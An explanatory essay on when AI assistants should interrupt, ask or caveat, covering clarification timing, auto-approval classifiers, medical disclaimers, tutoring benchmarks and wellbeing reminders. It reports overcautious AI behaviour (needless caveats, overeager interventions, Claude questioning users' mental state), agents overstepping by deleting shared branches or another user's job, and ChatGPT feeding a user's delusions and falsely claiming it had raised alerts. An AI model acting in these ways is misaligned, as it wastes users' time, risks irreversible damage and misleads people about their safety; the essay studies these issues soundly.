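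They measured how quickly an answer loses its value. They took 84 tasks, each missing a piece of information, and supplied it at different points, in a message written as though the user had just remembered it. The agents couldn't ask for it themselves. The table shows results from one set of tasks, in which agents use online tools. An agent counted as successful if at least one of its three attempts worked.

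| When the information arrived | Success when the goal was unclear | Success when the data source was unclear |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

Information about the goal was nearly as useful after 10% of the task as at the start, but it had lost most of its value by 30%. The tasks took only 6 to 20 steps, so 10% means the first or second step. Information about the data source was less useful at the start but lost its value more slowly, perhaps because an agent can find some of it on its own.

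The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that any clarification after the halfway point is worse than none, but the paper's own results contradict this. On a set of software repairs, agents that learned the goal 90% of the way through succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 46% for those that never learned it. On a third set, simulated office work, most attempts failed whatever the agents knew, and the timing of information about the goal made no reliable difference. The safest conclusion is that asking earlier is usually better, especially about what the user wants.

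When Gulati and colleagues let three models decide for themselves when to ask questions in 300 sessions of the office tasks, none asked early. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models have replaced all three and may behave differently.

An early question probably also disrupts the user less, because they are less likely to have moved on to other work, although Gulati and colleagues didn't measure this. But an agent can't ask everything at the start, because it may not discover that there are two possible data sources until it opens the files.

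### Asking for permission

An agent may know exactly what its user wants and still ask permission to proceed. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, launched with default settings that required approval for every command and file change, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026).

Users nearly always approved Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate at 93% in March 2026, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put it at 97% in August. By June, about half of command-line users had written standing rules that let certain commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

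If 97% of commands are harmless, a careful reviewer would approve 97% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. Anthropic has better evidence from an experiment in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks. Partway through, one approval request showed a plainly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

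The fall from 17% to 5% supports the argument that frequent approvals become automatic. But more than 80% of testers missed the danger even near the start, when they had little reason to be tired of prompts. They may have been less careful than they would be at work, because they were working on somebody else's code in a test environment where a mistake would not affect them. Some may not have understood the command, and showing fewer prompts would not solve either problem.

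People are more critical when an agent asks about something larger. Claude Code can present a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans. A plan comes early, when a correction wastes little work, and it concerns something only the user can judge. Neither is usually true of a request to run one command in the middle of a job. People may also ask for plans mainly on difficult jobs, where there is more to reject.

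Experienced users still supervise AI agents, but they rely less on approving each step and more on interrupting when they choose. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users interrupted the agent while it was working in 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

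Only a small share of agents' stops are requests for approval. When Anthropic had its model classify 500,000 completed turns, the most common reason Claude Code stopped was to offer a choice between approaches (35%), followed by getting test results or other diagnostic information (21%). It stopped to clarify a vague request in 13% of cases and to get approval in 11%. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. That pattern is sensible, but Anthropic concedes that some of the questions may be unnecessary or badly timed.

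### Fewer prompts

Developers first reduced the number of prompts with sandboxes, which let an agent work freely in a closed-off part of a computer. Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland report in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* that agents in the code editor Cursor stop 40% less often with a sandbox than without one. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing removed 84% of permission prompts.

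The next step was to let software answer the remaining requests. In OpenAI's coding agent Codex, they go to a second agent, which considers what the user asked for and how much damage the action could do. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and the other 720 would each have needed a person's approval under the old system. The second agent approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, and stopped to ask the user after the other three. If each request took a person ten seconds to answer, this would reduce the total time from two hours to half a minute.

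Anthropic's auto mode works in a similar way. It has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans since 14 August 2026, and in October the company announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps. If the software blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while manual approval blocked 13.6%. The gap may be smaller in real work, because the testers had no stake in the code and Anthropic, which commissioned the study, sells the product. But it would have to shrink a great deal to favour manual approval of every command.

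### Actions that can't be undone

The main objection to removing approvals is that some mistakes cannot be undone. An earlier Anthropic report describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work on a software project). The agent prepared to delete the copies on the shared server, though the user may have meant only those on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name without knowing whose it was.

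In these cases a question is worth asking even when a mistake is unlikely, because the loss is so much larger. Suppose a wrong deletion would take the programmer 40 hours to repair. A two-minute question is then worth asking if the chance of a mistake is above one in 1,200, assuming she would notice the mistake when asked. If she approved requests by reflex and noticed only 13.6% of the time, like the testers, the question would give her about a seventh of that protection, and the chance of a mistake would have to be above about one in 160.

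The arguments about habit and irreversible actions can both be right. An agent that asks before every action teaches its user to agree, and she will then agree to the deletion too. An agent that asked only before irreversible actions would ask far less often. Anthropic's model classified only 0.8% of nearly a million agent actions as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Even fresh testers missed most of the dangerous commands, so the request should also describe the consequence in plain words, such as "This deletes the branches for everyone on the team", which is harder to approve by accident than the command itself.

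This depends on software detecting which actions are dangerous, and it sometimes fails. In March, Anthropic's classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions, but it let through 17% of a small set of real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. It had usually detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic considered the classifier a substantial improvement for people who had switched the prompts off, though it was arguably worse for those who read every request carefully.

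Willison (2026), a software developer, accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that constant approvals don't keep people safe, but notes that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. He wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's results and would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm. Anthropic still advises people to review an agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

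## What do caveats and unrequested advice cost inside a reply?

Caveats inside a reply take time to read, and they can hide the answer or imply that the user is careless, though they don't stop the user's work or require a click to dismiss. If they are frequent, people may also stop noticing them, including the ones that matter. This last problem has the strongest evidence, most of it from hospitals.

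### Reading time and missing answers

Suppose the programmer asks what an error message means, and the reply ends with 60 words on naming conventions and consulting her team. At 240 words a minute, a typical reading speed for adults, the extra text takes 15 seconds to read. Forty such replies a day would take her ten minutes. She will probably skim instead and may miss a sentence she needed.

A cautious reply can also leave out part of the answer. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 language models on 19 written cases, nearly all describing someone with a mental health condition. Each case came in three versions, written as if by a clinician, a relative or the patient. One concerned binge-eating disorder, for which US regulators have approved only one drug, lisdexamfetamine. When asked simply what they would recommend, the models recommended the drug in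 92% of replies to clinicians, 36% to relatives and 18% to patients. When patients asked specifically about medication, 79% of replies recommended it.

Most patients would therefore have learned of the drug only if they knew to ask about medication. Some of the gap may be justified, because the clinician's version named the diagnosis while the others described symptoms. Models rarely told patients and relatives the dose, which is reasonable because a doctor has to prescribe the drug. But patients can't ask a doctor about a treatment they have never heard of, and advice to see a professional doesn't fully make up for that.

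### How common are medical disclaimers?

In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) counted disclaimers in replies to 500 health questions drawn from common web searches. They asked each model every question three times. They counted a reply as having a disclaimer only if the model said it wasn't a medical professional or wasn't qualified to give medical advice. Telling the user to see a doctor didn't count.

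| Year of model | Replies with a disclaimer | Differences between models |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% | Only GPT-3.5 Turbo tested |
| 2023 | 12.4% | 6% for Grok Beta, 16.5% for GPT-4 |
| 2024 | 7.5% | 2.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 57.2% for Gemini 1.5 Flash |
| 2025 | 0.97% | None for GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, about 2% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet |

The decline is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the first figure comes from a single model. The researchers also report a fall from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025 for questions about medical images. The 1.05% figure seems to be an error, since their results for the four 2025 models average about 10%.

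The early disclaimers were not concentrated where a mistake would be most dangerous. GPT-3.5 Turbo added one to 80.7% of its replies about mental health but only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions. Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer in every medical reply, adapted to the seriousness of the case. They found that models that interpreted images more accurately gave fewer disclaimers, which worries them. This could be sensible, since a more accurate model makes fewer errors to warn about. Their study didn't test whether disclaimers affect what patients do, so it can't show whether the worry is justified.

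In the later count by Flathers and colleagues, 11% of 35,055 replies contained a disclaimer of this kind, and 85% advised consulting a professional. Twenty-one models included the disclaimer in fewer than 2% of replies, while Qwen 3.5 Plus included it in 91%. The two studies used different questions, so these results don't mean that disclaimers have become common again. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was in both studies, included the disclaimer in only 4% to 24% of replies in the later one, depending on who was asking.

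The replies to clinicians contain the clearest examples of needless caveats. In 87% of its replies to clinicians, Qwen 3.5 Plus included a statement that it was an AI, that it was not a doctor, or that it was not qualified. Across all the models, 66% of replies to clinicians included advice to consult a professional. Some of that advice may have been useful, such as a suggestion to involve a specialist, and human coders often disagreed about which replies contained such advice. But models can adapt this advice to the reader. Claude Opus 4.5 gave it in 18% of replies to clinicians and 86% of replies to patients, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it to both groups more than 90% of the time.

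### Warnings that people stop noticing

Hospital prescribing software warns clinicians when a drug might interact with another or cause an allergic reaction. Clinicians dismiss most of these alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a 2025 review, reports that they override between 49% and 96% of drug-interaction alerts, with a median of 87%. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* gave the same range for alerts in general in 2017. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* reports that the override rate for allergy alerts at two large medical centres rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013.

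As with permission prompts, a high dismissal rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, because many alerts deserve to be dismissed. One hospital's system produced an average of 48 alerts per patient admission, and reviewers later judged 92% of them clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it to show 75% fewer alerts, and clinicians accepted the new version more readily. If the redesign removed only insignificant alerts, the share that mattered would have risen from one in twelve to about a third.

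Researchers explain this alert fatigue in two ways. People may have too much information and too little time, or repeated exposure may make them less responsive to a particular kind of alert. The first explanation suggests that an AI assistant should write shorter caveats, and the second that it should write fewer, because even a short caveat loses its effect if it appears every time. Fatigue from one kind of alert may also spread to others. After twenty reminders to test her code, the programmer might skip a warning that a command will delete invoices.

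The comparison with hospitals is imperfect because a clinician has to dismiss an alert, whereas a user can skip a caveat without doing anything. Skipping takes less effort, but it also leaves the company that makes the assistant with no record of how many people ignored the caveat.

Hospital research also suggests that warnings can be useful. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) cites research in which decision-support systems were associated with up to 81% fewer medication errors among inpatients. But it also argues that false alarms lead clinicians to override alerts out of habit and miss the ones that could prevent harm. It proposes identifying false alarms by using evidence that a patient has tolerated the drug. An AI assistant could similarly avoid repeating a warning that the user has already acted on.

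### Advice that makes people resist

People sometimes reject advice because they didn't ask for it. Psychologists call this reactance, the motivation to resist when someone seems to be limiting your freedom to choose. *Reactance to Recommendations* (Fitzsimons and Lehmann, 2004) reports four experiments in which consumers received recommendations from experts or software. When unsolicited advice contradicted their first impression of the options, people ignored it and sometimes deliberately chose the opposite.

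Later research supports parts of this account but doesn't repeat the experiments. *The contextual effects of advice solicitation on advice outcomes* surveyed people about advice they had recently received and ran a second study using imagined situations. People rated unsolicited advice as less useful than requested advice and were less likely to follow it, although this also depended on whether they had wanted advice. *Pushing Reactance Theory*, an online experiment with 955 people, found that reactance theory explained responses to advice better than the alternatives tested.

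The survey also covered threats to "face", meaning a person's wish for others to respect them. A reminder to consult the team before touching billing code implies that the programmer might not have thought of it. If she has already spoken to her team, she learns nothing from the reminder and may find it condescending. It is less clear whether people take such remarks as personally from software as from a colleague.

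Reactance is a problem for an assistant because advice that contradicts the user is often the most valuable kind. Suppose the programmer has ruled out the first function, but the assistant finds the error there. It should tell her, even though she may resist. She would probably accept an input and the wrong output it produces more readily than an instruction to look again, because she can check them herself. This is an inference, because Fitzsimons and Lehmann studied choices between products, where there may be no right answer to check.

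### What developers ask of their models

In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its model to behave, Askell and Carlsmith list "excessive warnings, disclaimers, or caveats" among the failings that make the model more annoying and less useful. They also list moralizing when nobody has asked for ethical guidance and checking in more than necessary on simple tasks. They worry that training a model to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this doesn't serve the person, might teach it to care more about protecting itself than about helping.

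Under the constitution, Claude should also mention some things that users haven't asked about. For example, if Claude notices other bugs while fixing the one it was asked about, it should point them out, because the user probably wants the whole program to work, but it needn't necessarily fix them. This is a good compromise for the programmer, because a sentence about a second bug takes her a few seconds to read, whereas an unrequested fix would give her more code to check.

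OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage on how GPT should treat people who may be overlooking something. GPT should consider how they would respond to relevant information or a chance to think again. For example, it might help someone reflect before they send an angry email. But it shouldn't act on its own prediction of what they would eventually decide, because the Spec says doing so would risk "paternalism or worse".

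OpenAI also removed most of the Model Spec's detailed style guidance, and the model is now supposed to adapt its style to what people prefer, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This should reduce needless caveats if the model correctly learns that a user dislikes them. On the same day, OpenAI made GPT-6's replies shorter and less flattering for people on its free and cheapest plans (Releasebot, *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, 2026).

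The two companies largely agree that the model should mention something important the user has missed, then leave the decision to the user. The hard part is judging what is important enough to mention. Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

Models don't always follow such rules. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against their developers' published rules. The highest average score was 84%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Anthropic's constitution at the time. GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's rules and did worse on some of them, including those on medical, legal and other regulated advice. Both models are now old, and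 a model from the same company scored each one.

### Which caveats are worth reading?

The main argument for caveats is that models can be wrong while sounding certain. An earlier version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) listed expressing uncertainty as one way to limit the harm from a model's mistakes. A caveat can limit that harm only if it changes how the user treats the reply, for instance by prompting her to check it.

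Suppose an assistant gives 100 replies and five are wrong. If all 100 carry the same disclaimer, it doesn't help the user find the five. At five minutes each, checking every reply would take more than eight hours, so she will probably ignore the disclaimer. Now suppose the assistant adds a caveat to only ten replies, including four of the wrong ones. Checking those ten takes 50 minutes and catches four of the five mistakes. The fifth becomes a little more dangerous, though, because she may assume a reply without a caveat is correct.

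The same reply can include either kind of caveat. Suppose the assistant has advised the programmer to round the invoice total once, after adding up the items.

| Caveat | What she learns | What she can do |
|---|---|---|
| "AI can make mistakes. Please test this before using it." | Nothing she didn't know | Test everything, as she would have done anyway |
| "I haven't seen the refund code. If it rounds each item, refunds may be a cent out." | Where the advice might fail | Check one function |

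The second caveat is longer but more useful. It also does more harm if it is wrong, because she may spend five minutes on refund code that was never at risk. Specific caveats are therefore worth adding only if the model can identify the limits of its answer reasonably well.

Models already write many caveats of this kind. In the mental health study, 541 replies mentioned a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative, for generalized anxiety. All but two warned about dependence, set a time limit or said the drug shouldn't be the first choice. This information helps a patient use the answer, whereas "I am not a doctor" only describes who gave it. The researchers found these caveats by searching for keywords, which can't show whether a patient would notice or understand them.

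People can also notice a caveat, and trust the assistant less because of it, without making a better decision. If 95 of 100 replies are correct, a general disclaimer might make people more suspicious of all 100, so that they reject some of the correct ones. A patient might understand a warning about dependence and still take the drug for too long. A fair test of a caveat would measure whether people reject more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. The two counts of medical disclaimers didn't measure any effect on readers.

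Placement probably also matters. Flathers and colleagues point out that someone skimming a reply may notice only the recommendation and miss the advice against it. A qualification is harder to miss in the same sentence as the claim it limits, as in "two to four weeks of clonazepam while the other drug takes effect". If a command can't be undone, the warning should come before it, since the user may copy the command without reading further. If the whole answer is a guess, the assistant should say so at the start. A general statement about AI errors could appear once, when someone first uses the assistant, unless the law requires it more often.

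### Closing offers

Many replies end with an offer of more help, such as "Would you like me to write tests for this function too?" Unlike a caveat, an offer doesn't qualify the answer, so ignoring it can't lead the user to misuse the answer. It takes about three seconds to read, and she doesn't have to respond.

An offer at the end of a reply comes just as the programmer is about to return to her code with the answer. Like the panel's offer of tests, it can draw her away from the bug. If every reply ends with an offer, she may also learn to skip the last line and miss a warning when the assistant puts one there.

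A company that measures success by message count has a reason to like offers of more help at the end of a reply, because each accepted offer adds at least one more exchange. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, by being useful enough that people choose to come back.

Some offers are helpful because they contain information. If the assistant writes "The refund page uses the same rounding. Should I check it?", the programmer learns about a possible problem even if she declines. An offer to do something she has already requested makes her send another message to get it. "Let me know if you need anything else" adds nothing, since she can already ask.

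## When is an unwelcome interjection still justified?

People can't ask about mistakes they haven't noticed, so an assistant that only answers questions will sometimes let its user do damage that one sentence could have prevented. Suppose the programmer has fixed the rounding and is about to test the change on the shop's live database, which she believes is a copy. She won't want a panel to open at that moment, but she would be much angrier later if the assistant hadn't warned her.

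Few people would object to that interruption. An assistant might also interrupt to protect someone from harm or to serve a longer-term goal, and each of these reasons needs its own evidence.

| Reason to interrupt | Example | What the assistant needs evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| The user doesn't know of an error | She is about to run a test on the live database | That the error is real and she is unlikely to notice it in time |
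| The user is on a harmful course | She knows the database is live, but after 16 hours at work she means to rewrite last year's invoices by hand | That serious harm is likely, and who would suffer it |
| The task defeats a longer-term goal | She asks for a finished fix, though she takes over the billing code next month and wants to learn how it works | That she still has the goal, and that the task really works against it |

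The assistant can confirm the error by checking the database's address, but it has to predict harm to the user's goals, and usually only the user can say what those goals are. An assistant that reliably finds bugs may therefore be bad at judging whether a programmer should go to bed.

### Errors the user might find alone

An assistant that correctly spots an error isn't always justified in interrupting, because the user may be about to find it herself. Teachers often face this problem, since a hint can save a pupil from floundering but also take away practice at finding mistakes. Education researchers call the choice between giving and withholding help the assistance dilemma.

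In *AI Assistants Overassist*, Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested how AI models decide when to interject. In their benchmark, Int-Bench, a small language model plays a student and writes out its reasoning on a math problem, debugging task or brain teaser. Another model plays the teacher and reads this reasoning 50 characters at a time. After each piece, the teacher either waits or sends the only message it is allowed, and the student then continues to an answer.

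Across 1,500 problems, four teacher models intervened 90% of the time, on average after only 18% of the student's reasoning. The student got 43% of the answers right without help, so the teachers interrupted it on at least a third of the problems when it would have succeeded alone. GPT-5.2 intervened on 98% of the problems the student would have solved. Instructing teachers to intervene only if truly necessary made little difference.

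About 25% of the messages turned a wrong answer into a right one, while 5% did the reverse. But they didn't reliably help the student with a related problem afterwards. When the teachers could see the whole attempt and whether the answer was right, they intervened on 54% of problems and hardly ever when the student had succeeded. This suggests that the models mainly struggled to predict from unfinished work whether an attempt would fail, which is also difficult for an assistant in a code editor.

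Training may contribute to the problem. *DICE* (2026), another tutoring benchmark, notes that developers usually train AI tutors to produce the teacher's next remark, which assumes that a remark is needed. The benchmark treats whether to step in and what to say as separate decisions.

Teo and colleagues also asked 50 people to play the teacher on 30 of the brain teasers. Those who read the reasoning piece by piece intervened in 74% of attempts, compared with 94% for the models. On average, they had seen 74% of the reasoning before they intervened, while the models had seen 24%. Their messages gave away the full solution 5% of the time, compared with 14% for the models. These volunteers came from a recruitment website, not from schools, and the student was software that doesn't get frustrated. The benchmark is therefore better evidence of how readily these models interrupt than of how interruptions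 affect a learner.

Experiments with real students have had mixed results. In *Hints*, Razzaq and Heffernan compared two versions of an algebra program with 72 pupils aged 12 to 14. One showed a hint automatically after every error, and the other showed one only when the pupil asked. Among the 61 who used both, scores rose by 14 percentage points with hints on request and 4 with automatic hints. The difference came mainly from pupils who asked for many hints. Each test had only four questions, and the pupils were already used to asking for hints, so the size of the advantage for hints on request is uncertain.

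An error may be a poor signal that someone needs help. Maniktala, Isvik and colleagues (2020), in *Extending the Hint Factory for the assistance dilemma*, instead used predictions to decide when to help. Their program taught university students to construct logical proofs. Before each step, it used data from earlier students to predict whether the step would be unproductive. When it predicted an unproductive step, it showed a partly worked step, which the student still had to justify.

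Of the 111 students who finished, those who received these unsolicited hints during practice took 18 minutes on a later test without hints, while those who could only ask for hints took 29 minutes. The first group also wrote somewhat shorter proofs, though that difference was borderline. They had received more hints, an average of 34 compared with 14, so better timing may not explain the whole advantage.

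But Maniktala and colleagues conclude that too many hints can do harm. In earlier terms, the program gave some students hints at random on a third or more of their steps, and those who received more of these hints took longer on the test. However, a student who needed more steps would also have received more random hints, so some of the slowness may have preceded the hints. The researchers adjusted for earlier test performance, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

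A newer tutor follows a cautious policy. In *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics* (Kotalwar, Purkayastha and colleagues, 2026), 117 adults solved calculus problems on paper under a phone camera. For some of them, the tutor could see the page and speak up unprompted, but by default it waited. It could point out a serious error after seeing it once, but it could help someone who seemed stuck only after seeing the same step unresolved over a set period. A pause alone didn't count. The tutor sent about four unprompted messages per person in 35 minutes.

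People rated this help as supportive, and about a third wanted it more often, but it isn't clear that it taught them more. Their test scores were two-thirds of a point higher, out of nine, than those of people whose tutor saw the page but waited for questions, and the experiment was too small to reliably detect a difference of less than about 1.3 points.

A tutor can also limit the harm of a badly timed intervention by letting the pupil refuse it. In a British classroom trial reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a wrong first answer triggered a tutoring chat that pupils could cancel at any time.

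The argument for letting people find their own mistakes is weaker for the programmer, because she isn't fixing invoices for practice. She would gain nothing by discovering for herself that she had run a test on the live database.

### Slowing people down for their own good

A writer may want both to finish a paragraph and to become a better writer. A chatbot that supplies the paragraph helps with the first goal but hinders the second. Some designers therefore add friction, deliberate obstacles that make people do more of the work.

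In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) tested six friction designs with 24 people. Each person wrote eight paragraphs of 50 to 80 words, one with each design, one with an ordinary chatbot and one without AI. They rated their sense of ownership from 1 to 5, and the average with the ordinary chatbot was 2.0. Writing took about half an hour of the session. After an interview and some arithmetic, they tried to recall their paragraphs, then to pick out their own sentences from similar ones.

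| Design | Increase in ownership | Significantly better recall | Significantly better recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot only asks questions | 2.25 | Yes | Yes |
| The user must write at least 20 words and gets back about half as many | 1.92 | Yes | No |
| The chatbot replies with one sentence at a time | 1.38 | Yes | Yes |
| The reply is visible for 15 seconds at a time | 1.21 | Yes | No |
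| The user must draft an answer before seeing the chatbot's | 1.04 | No | No |
| The user must hold down four keys to see the reply | 1.00 | Yes | No |

All six designs took longer than the ordinary chatbot and increased workload. The 20-word minimum roughly doubled the average time, from 3.2 minutes to 6.6. The chatbot that only asked questions took 6.1 minutes but produced the largest gain in recall, from 0.38 with the ordinary chatbot to about 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1.

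Friction looks less favourable when compared with writing alone. People who wrote without AI finished faster on average than people using any of the six designs, felt more ownership and had the highest recall score, 0.88. Someone who wants to remember and own a short paragraph would apparently do better to write it without the chatbot. Friction might be more useful on longer tasks, where people need some of the chatbot's help. Chen and Gero didn't grade the paragraphs, and a memory test in the same session can't show whether anyone became a better writer.

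The same obstacle also suited some people but not others. One participant found the chatbot's questions helpful for critical thinking, but another had already decided what to argue and wanted supporting information, so the questions only got in the way. Some people put effort into getting around the obstacles, for example by typing strings of repeated letters to reach 20 words, which served neither their task nor any longer-term goal.

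These designs are harsher than most interjections because people couldn't ignore them. An assistant that offered the programmer a question as well as an answer would probably take less of her time, but she might also learn less, because she could skip the question.

### Checking on the user's wellbeing

Wellbeing check-ins are meant to protect people from harm. OpenAI began showing break reminders in long ChatGPT conversations on 4 August 2025. The example in OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) tells users they have been chatting for a while and asks if this is a good time for a break. Neither of its two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", lets people report that the reminder got in their way, so clicks would be a poor measure of how often it did.

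OpenAI has since made its break reminders more frequent for teenagers who use ChatGPT for long periods, as *ChatGPT will now remind teens to take breaks* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reported in July. In August it launched a separate version for teenagers and automatically moved users into it if its software estimated that they were under 18. Reminders in this version appear after 90 minutes of use within three hours, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026). They also tell teenagers that they are talking to an AI and can take their time over a reply, as The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s* reports.

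The length of a conversation is easy to measure but is weak evidence of harm, because a three-hour conversation might be about a delusion, a tax return or an extra cent.

In 2025 Anthropic began adding a hidden note to long conversations with Claude, instructing it to look for signs of mania, psychosis or a loss of touch with reality, and to raise any concerns openly. Users complained online that Claude then questioned their state of mind during ordinary work. These complaints can't show how often this happened, but they do show how such a check can go wrong. An unfounded question about someone's sanity is insulting and hard to answer, so it is worse than the small nuisance of an unnecessary suggestion to take a break.

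Still, some people need an interruption. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks. Over nearly a month, ChatGPT encouraged Brooks to believe that the fate of the world depended on him and that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet, and it urged him to contact government agencies. This happened in May 2025, before OpenAI introduced the break reminders.

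A reminder might have given Brooks a chance to step back, but he thought he was saving the world, so he had an obvious reason to click "Keep chatting". ChatGPT's messages to Brooks were better evidence of danger. Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, found that the company's safety tools repeatedly flag them. In a case like this, the assistant should first stop encouraging the delusion, because a polite check-in between messages that confirm it would do little good.

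A system that promises help in a check-in also has to be able to provide it. ChatGPT gave Brooks reason to distrust anything it told him about his safety. When he realized what had happened and asked it to report the conversation to OpenAI, it told him that it had raised several alerts and that people would review them. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could neither raise alerts nor trigger a human review.

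There doesn't seem to be a published study of whether chatbot break reminders help anyone. Neither OpenAI's 2025 announcement nor its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) gives figures on their effect. The closest evidence comes from other technology. Chen and Gero cite research in which goal reminders, time limits and similar obstacles reduced distraction and mindless scrolling but also annoyed people. Someone scrolling out of habit may need only a nudge to stop, so these results may not apply to someone who is delusional or working to a deadline.

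### Notices required by law

Some reminders are compulsory. New York's law on AI companions (General Business Law, Article 47), which took effect on 5 November 2025, requires a notice that the user isn't communicating with a human. The notice is required at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. This applies to adults as well as children.

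California's Senate Bill 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires companies to give a notice every three hours to users they know are minors. The notice must remind them to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. OpenAI's limit for teenagers is 90 minutes.

Both laws cover chatbots that can act as companions, so they don't affect the panel in the programmer's editor. New York's definition of a companion includes asking unprompted questions about emotions, remembering earlier conversations, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. Adding emotional check-ins to an assistant could therefore make the law more likely to apply.

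Users can easily learn to ignore a notice on a timer, as they can a disclaimer on every reply. But a fixed rule has advantages over leaving the decision to the company. A regulator can easily check whether the notice appeared, and a company that profits from long conversations can't decide that its users don't need one. Once every three hours is also rare enough to disturb each user only slightly.

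### Paternalism and consent in advance

An assistant that interrupts people for their own good may be paternalistic, meaning that it puts its judgement of their interests above theirs. A company could also defend almost any interjection as being for the user's own good, since it can always claim that users will be grateful later.

This objection is weak when the assistant is pointing out an error. Telling the programmer that the database is live gives her a fact she would want without changing her aim, and she can still run the test. The objection also doesn't cover harm to other people, such as the customers whose invoices she might damage. It is strongest when someone knows the facts, puts nobody else at risk and wants to carry on.

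An unwelcome interjection can be justified if the user consented to it in advance. The programmer knows that she makes bad decisions late at night, so one afternoon she asks the assistant to interrupt if she edits the live system after midnight. At half past twelve she doesn't want the message, but the assistant is doing what she asked. Many of Chen and Gero's participants asked for something similar when they designed their own chatbot. They wanted to switch between questions and direct help, or to turn particular obstacles on and off.

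OpenAI's version for teenagers has a feature of this kind called Study Hours, which sets times when ChatGPT guides the user through problems step by step. A teenager who chooses these hours has consented in advance. Parents can also set them, but then the justification is parental authority rather than the teenager's consent. The break reminders are on by default, so they don't depend on anyone's consent.

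Consent also has to be specific. Someone who accepts "helpful reminders" hasn't agreed to questions about their mental health. People sometimes have good reasons to change their minds, too. If the shop sends incorrect invoices at one in the morning, the programmer's midnight rule no longer serves her. The assistant should remind her of the rule and let her continue. If she expects to dismiss the reminder by reflex, she could also ask in advance for a two-minute delay.

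Consent in advance answers the objection well when the interjection serves a longer-term goal, because the user has stated that goal herself. It helps much less in a case like Brooks's, because few people expect to become deluded and plan for it, and those who are deluded may reject the warning they most need. An interruption in such a case needs strong evidence of serious harm and should restrict the person as little as possible. The assistant could tell the user which of its earlier claims were false and suggest talking to someone they trust, without claiming to diagnose them.

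### One message, two users

Suppose the programmer and an apprentice both ask an assistant where the extra cent comes from. The code is the same, and the assistant already knows the answer. It first sends each of them this message: "Which function changes the total? Try printing it after each one."

The apprentice is taking a debugging course and working on a practice copy. That morning, he told the assistant to ask questions before giving answers. He doesn't want the assistant's question now because he would like to finish before lunch, but it serves a goal he has stated, and no customer is waiting. He will probably also remember the method better if he tries it himself. If he is still stuck after an honest attempt, the assistant should give him more help.

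The programmer already knows how to trace a total through three functions, and she has never asked the assistant to teach her. She needs an answer because customers are receiving wrong invoices. Asking her the same question would only delay the repair, so the assistant should just tell her where the cent comes from.

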